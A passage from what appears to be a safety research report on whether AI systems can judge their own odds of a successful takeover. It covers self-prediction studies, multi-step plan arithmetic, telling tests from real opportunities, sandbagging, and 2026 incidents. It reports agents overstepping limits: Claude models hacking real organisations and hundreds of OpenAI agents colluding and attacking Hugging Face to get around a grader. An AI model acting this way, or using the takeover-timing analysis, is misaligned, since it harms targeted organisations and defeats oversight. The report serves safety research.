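| Garikaparthi | GPT-5 (2025) | Mixed: GPT-5's time estimates tracked the actual times better than GPT-4o's but were further off |
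| Barkan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025) | Only in the Claude family for short tasks; none in general for long ones |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | No clear pattern among the three |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6 (2026) | The largest model discriminated worst |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | The main results cover one model |

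The table includes no models from the second half of 2026. Hathidara's models are even older, and they show what training can do for a small model rather than how the strongest models behave.

Size alone doesn't seem to make a model better at predicting its own success. In the web research tasks, Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.80 for its final confidence. The smallest model, with 27 billion parameters, had 0.86.

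The disagreement may come partly from the kind of task tested. Ackerman found clear improvement on single questions, where a model either knows the answer or can work it out fairly quickly. A long coding job can fail at any of dozens of steps, so a model has to foresee problems to predict whether it will succeed. Newer models could be getting better at predicting their success on single questions without getting much better at predicting it on long jobs.

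Researchers also move to harder tasks as models improve, which can hide progress in self-prediction. A model that solves 80% of the problems in an old collection might solve 25% in a new one. If it predicts 85% in both cases, its overconfidence rises from 5 percentage points to 60. The contracts experiment largely avoids this problem because every model could solve exactly half of the tasks. In it, more capable models tended to learn more from their failures, though there were exceptions.

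Past trends may be a poor guide because developers have mostly trained models to do tasks, not to predict whether they can do them. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models. Hathidara's results suggest that a company could deliberately produce some of that improvement by adding a reward for accurate confidence to its existing training.

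## Whether those results carry over to judging a takeover

Nearly all the measurements of self-prediction come from coding, web research and quiz questions. A takeover would differ from these tasks in several ways, and the differences don't all push an AI's estimate in the same direction.

| Feature | Ordinary coding task | Takeover | Likely effect on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples | Plenty | None | Larger errors, in either direction |
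| Feedback along the way | The program runs or crashes | Little, and possibly too late | Existing overconfidence goes uncorrected |
| Number of attempts | Often several | Perhaps one | Too high, if the AI judges itself by tasks that allow retries |
| Length | Usually hours at most | A long chain of steps | Too high, if the AI overrates each step |
| Ways to succeed | Usually few | Possibly many | Too low, if the AI overlooks some |
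| Opponents | None | People and other AIs that respond | Either way, depending on what the AI assumes about them |
| Abilities required | Mostly familiar ones | Perhaps some the AI has never used | Too low, if it doesn't know it has them |
| Whether the situation is real | Matters little | Decisive | Too low if the AI suspects a test wrongly, too high if it misses one |

Nobody knows how large these effects are, so there is no way to add them up.

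### No rehearsal and no second attempt

A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much this helps. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models problems from five collections and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. In one version of the test, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved.

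On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 points without it. On software problems, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Even the gains without feedback are overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and the model had no way to identify which one.

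An AI that judged itself by its usual results would therefore overestimate what it could do in a single attempt without feedback. It could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into simulated networks, and some of its ordinary work might amount to practice, but it couldn't rehearse dealing with the world's reaction.

### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, all of which must work, and the AI gives each a 95% chance of working. Its estimate for the whole plan is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each step really has an 85% chance, the plan's actual chance is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The AI overestimates each step by 10 points but the whole plan by about 40, so an AI that requires a 50% chance of success would wrongly go ahead.

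A longer plan doesn't always make an overconfident AI more dangerous. With a twenty-step plan, the AI estimates a 36% chance of success, while the actual chance is 4%. The estimate is nine times too high, but it is still below the AI's threshold for acting, so the AI waits. The longest plan it would attempt has 13 steps, with an estimated chance of 51% and an actual chance of 12%.

All this assumes that the AI multiplies its estimates for the ten steps. It might instead conclude that the plan is easy because each step is easy. The steps might also not be independent. If all ten depend on the same thing, such as whether anyone is watching, they succeed or fail together, and the plan's actual chance of success is 85%. An AI that multiplied its ten estimates would then be too pessimistic, at 60%.

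Retries have a similar effect. If the AI could retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, a step with an 85% chance would work about 98% of the time, and the whole plan would work about 80% of the time. An AI that didn't account for retries would again estimate 60%, this time 20 points too low.

An AI could also overlook some routes to success. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance that at least one works, but an AI that has thought of only one of them will put its chance at 30%. The extra routes raise the chance of success only if a failure on one leaves the others open. If the first failure alerts everyone, 30% may be about right.

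### Opponents who respond

An AI attempting a takeover would have to guess how the people resisting it would change what they were doing, whereas a software bug doesn't change when a programmer gets close to fixing it.

Current agents seem too willing to guess. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, tasks with missing information that they could ask a human to supply. On software tasks, none caught more than half of the gaps, and they tended to fill the rest with confident guesses based on common patterns. They did slightly better on database tasks, where the missing details were more specialised and so easier to recognise as missing.

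Suppose an AI's takeover attempt has a 70% chance of success against careless defenders and a 10% chance against alert ones. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely, its estimate should be 40%. If it guesses that the defenders are careless and then forgets that this was a guess, its estimate is 70%. The opposite guess gives 10%. These errors cancel out on average, but if the AI acts only when its estimate is at least 60%, only the optimistic guess leads to an attempt, and half of those attempts would face alert defenders.

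### Abilities that ordinary use does not show

Researchers try better prompts, better tools, more computing time or a little extra training to find out the most a model can do. They call this capability elicitation, and it sometimes reveals much more ability than ordinary use does.

McFadyen and colleagues mainly varied how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model could process before it had to stop. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added an average of 12 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to five million also added 12 points. On a set of medical problems, going from 16,000 to ten million added only 0.3 points. One set of software problems also gained 0.3 points, but the limit only rose from 16 million to 30 million. The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample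 had only 12 problems. But newer models usually reached higher scores at high limits, so a test with a low fixed limit may understate their abilities more than those of older models. All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

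Extra training can recover abilities that a model hides. To study this, researchers make "password-locked" models, which they train to answer badly unless a password appears in the prompt. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the most common remedy, training such a model on a small number of correct answers. Prompts alone are less reliable. Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

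The AI may know no more about these abilities than its developers do. If it usually works with a small budget, it has seen the same failures they have. It may not remember its other conversations, and much of what it has read about AI describes older models. It also can't easily imagine what it would do after training it has never had.

A model can use an ability in one setting and lack it in another. In *AllocBench* (2026), models had a limited budget and did best to wait until they had seen which kinds of item kept coming up. Four models waited more than 70% of the time when the problem was abstract, but none waited more than 12% of the time when the same problem appeared as a choice about using tools. Claude Opus 4.8 committed at first sight in 4% of cases in the abstract version and 99% in the tool-use version.

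The evidence is mixed on how well an AI can find its own hidden abilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, when shown records of an agent's failures and asked to improve the agent's software, made broad changes based on a single run and didn't fix the basic problems. GPT-5.5 did better in Chen and colleagues' study of impossible tasks, where it improved its own behaviour by proposing new versions of its software over eight rounds while a program kept the best. When the program also rewarded finishing possible tasks, completion of those tasks rose from 56% to 72%, though only on the tasks used for the selection. An AI may therefore be able to find hidden ability when something scores every change, but nothing would do that for a takeover.

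A hidden ability makes the AI's estimate too low only if the ability would appear during an attempt. If the AI just needs to work longer than it expects to use the ability, it will discover this during the attempt, so its actual chance p already includes the ability. If the ability requires training that only the developers can provide, it wouldn't help an attempt made today, so p doesn't include it. Developers who then give the AI that training, perhaps to measure how dangerous the AI is, could raise p without the AI realising.

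### A real opportunity or a test

An AI that finds an unguarded way to take over might be looking at a test. If so, the attempt will fail and expose the AI. Its estimate q should therefore be its chance of winning if the opportunity is real, multiplied by the probability that it is real.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which was which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested beat the company's older ones. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents' work.

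In a side experiment, the models also classed about half of real coding sessions as tests. Asking them whether they were being tested may have made them suspicious, and a model might never consider the possibility unless someone asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

An AI that is good at recognising tests may still be unable to tell that an opportunity is real. Suppose that one in a hundred apparent opportunities is real and the rest are tests, and that the AI dismisses 90% of the tests and accepts 80% of the real opportunities. Out of 10,000, it accepts 80 real ones and 990 tests, so only about 7% of those it accepts are real. It would therefore put its chance of success at about 7%, even if it were certain that it would succeed whenever the opportunity was real.

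If the same AI learned to dismiss 99.9% of the tests, it would accept only about ten of them, and the probability would rise to 89%. Realistic tests can therefore keep an AI's estimate low for a long time, but the estimate can then rise quite suddenly as models get better at recognising the tests.

What a model says about being tested is an imperfect guide to whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal processing. It considers what a model expresses separately. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one company's model because the model so often said it was being tested.

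### What agents believed in the incidents of 2026

Two investigations from the summer of 2026 give some idea of how AI agents understand their situation when their actions have real consequences, though none of the incidents they examined was a takeover attempt.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. They mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

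Three models reacted differently as signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases out of about 141,000 runs.

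A misaligned AI that made Mythos 5's mistake would let a real opportunity pass, thinking it was fake. But the incidents also show that an AI can do real damage without having concluded that an attack on the world would succeed, because it thinks its target is fake. Expecting competent defenders could have been a mistake too, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

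The other investigation concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to get a passing score on a hacking test, and many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

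Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned them that score. They didn't submit them, because they had inferred from a published paper about the test that a grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the supposed check, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

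The agents were already able to pass the test but didn't know it, and this didn't make them harmless. Because they thought they couldn't succeed yet, they looked for more information and access. The underestimating AI in the running example only waits until its estimate rises. A real AI in its position might spend that time making itself stronger, which would raise p faster but also make the AI easier to catch.

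Together, the agents also achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have, even if it had run for a very long time. An agent would have underestimated its prospects if it had judged them before finding the others.

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The incident is limited evidence about self-prediction, because nobody asked the agents for probabilities beforehand. But it shows that hundreds of capable agents can share the same false belief about their opponent and act on it for days.

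### Evidence that would bear on takeover directly

Researchers could learn more without dangerous trials by testing self-prediction on harmless tasks that are long, have an opponent and allow only one attempt. One such task could be attacking a sealed-off, simulated computer network defended by people or another AI. The AI Security Institute already uses a simulated attack with 32 milestones. Before starting, a model could estimate its chances of reaching each milestone and of finishing, which would show whether small errors multiply as they do in the ten-step example.

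Twenty tasks could reveal a large error in an AI's estimate of its own chances. If an AI gave itself a 60% chance on each of 20 independent tasks and was right, it would succeed on four or fewer only about once in 3,000 times. If its actual chance was 20%, it would typically succeed on about four. Detecting an error of 10 percentage points would take about a hundred tasks.

Barkan and colleagues suggest using tasks from AI control research, in which a model tries to slip harmful code past a monitor. The model's predictions of its own success would show how reliably it can recognise a workable opportunity. Researchers could also study unrecognised skill by asking a model how much it would improve with ten times the compute or a little training, then testing its answer.

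These tests rely on the model stating its estimate truthfully. In the contracts experiment, models' choices matched their stated estimates, but those models had no obvious reason to lie. A misaligned AI could give honest estimates on every task researchers can check and a false one about takeover. It could also lie about whether it thinks it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues acknowledge that neither their work nor earlier studies have tested whether models are honest about this.

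A hidden belief is harder to bring out than a hidden skill. Researchers can recover a skill by training a model on correct answers, but they have no correct answers to train on when they want to learn what an AI really thinks its chances of taking over are. They could practise on a model whose estimates they already know. They would record its honest estimates, train it to understate them unless it sees a password, and then try to recover the original numbers.

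Success would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to an AI that had learned by itself to conceal its aims. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovered hidden skills by editing a model's internal activity while the model ran. The edits that worked on models trained to hide a skill did not work on models only instructed to hide it.
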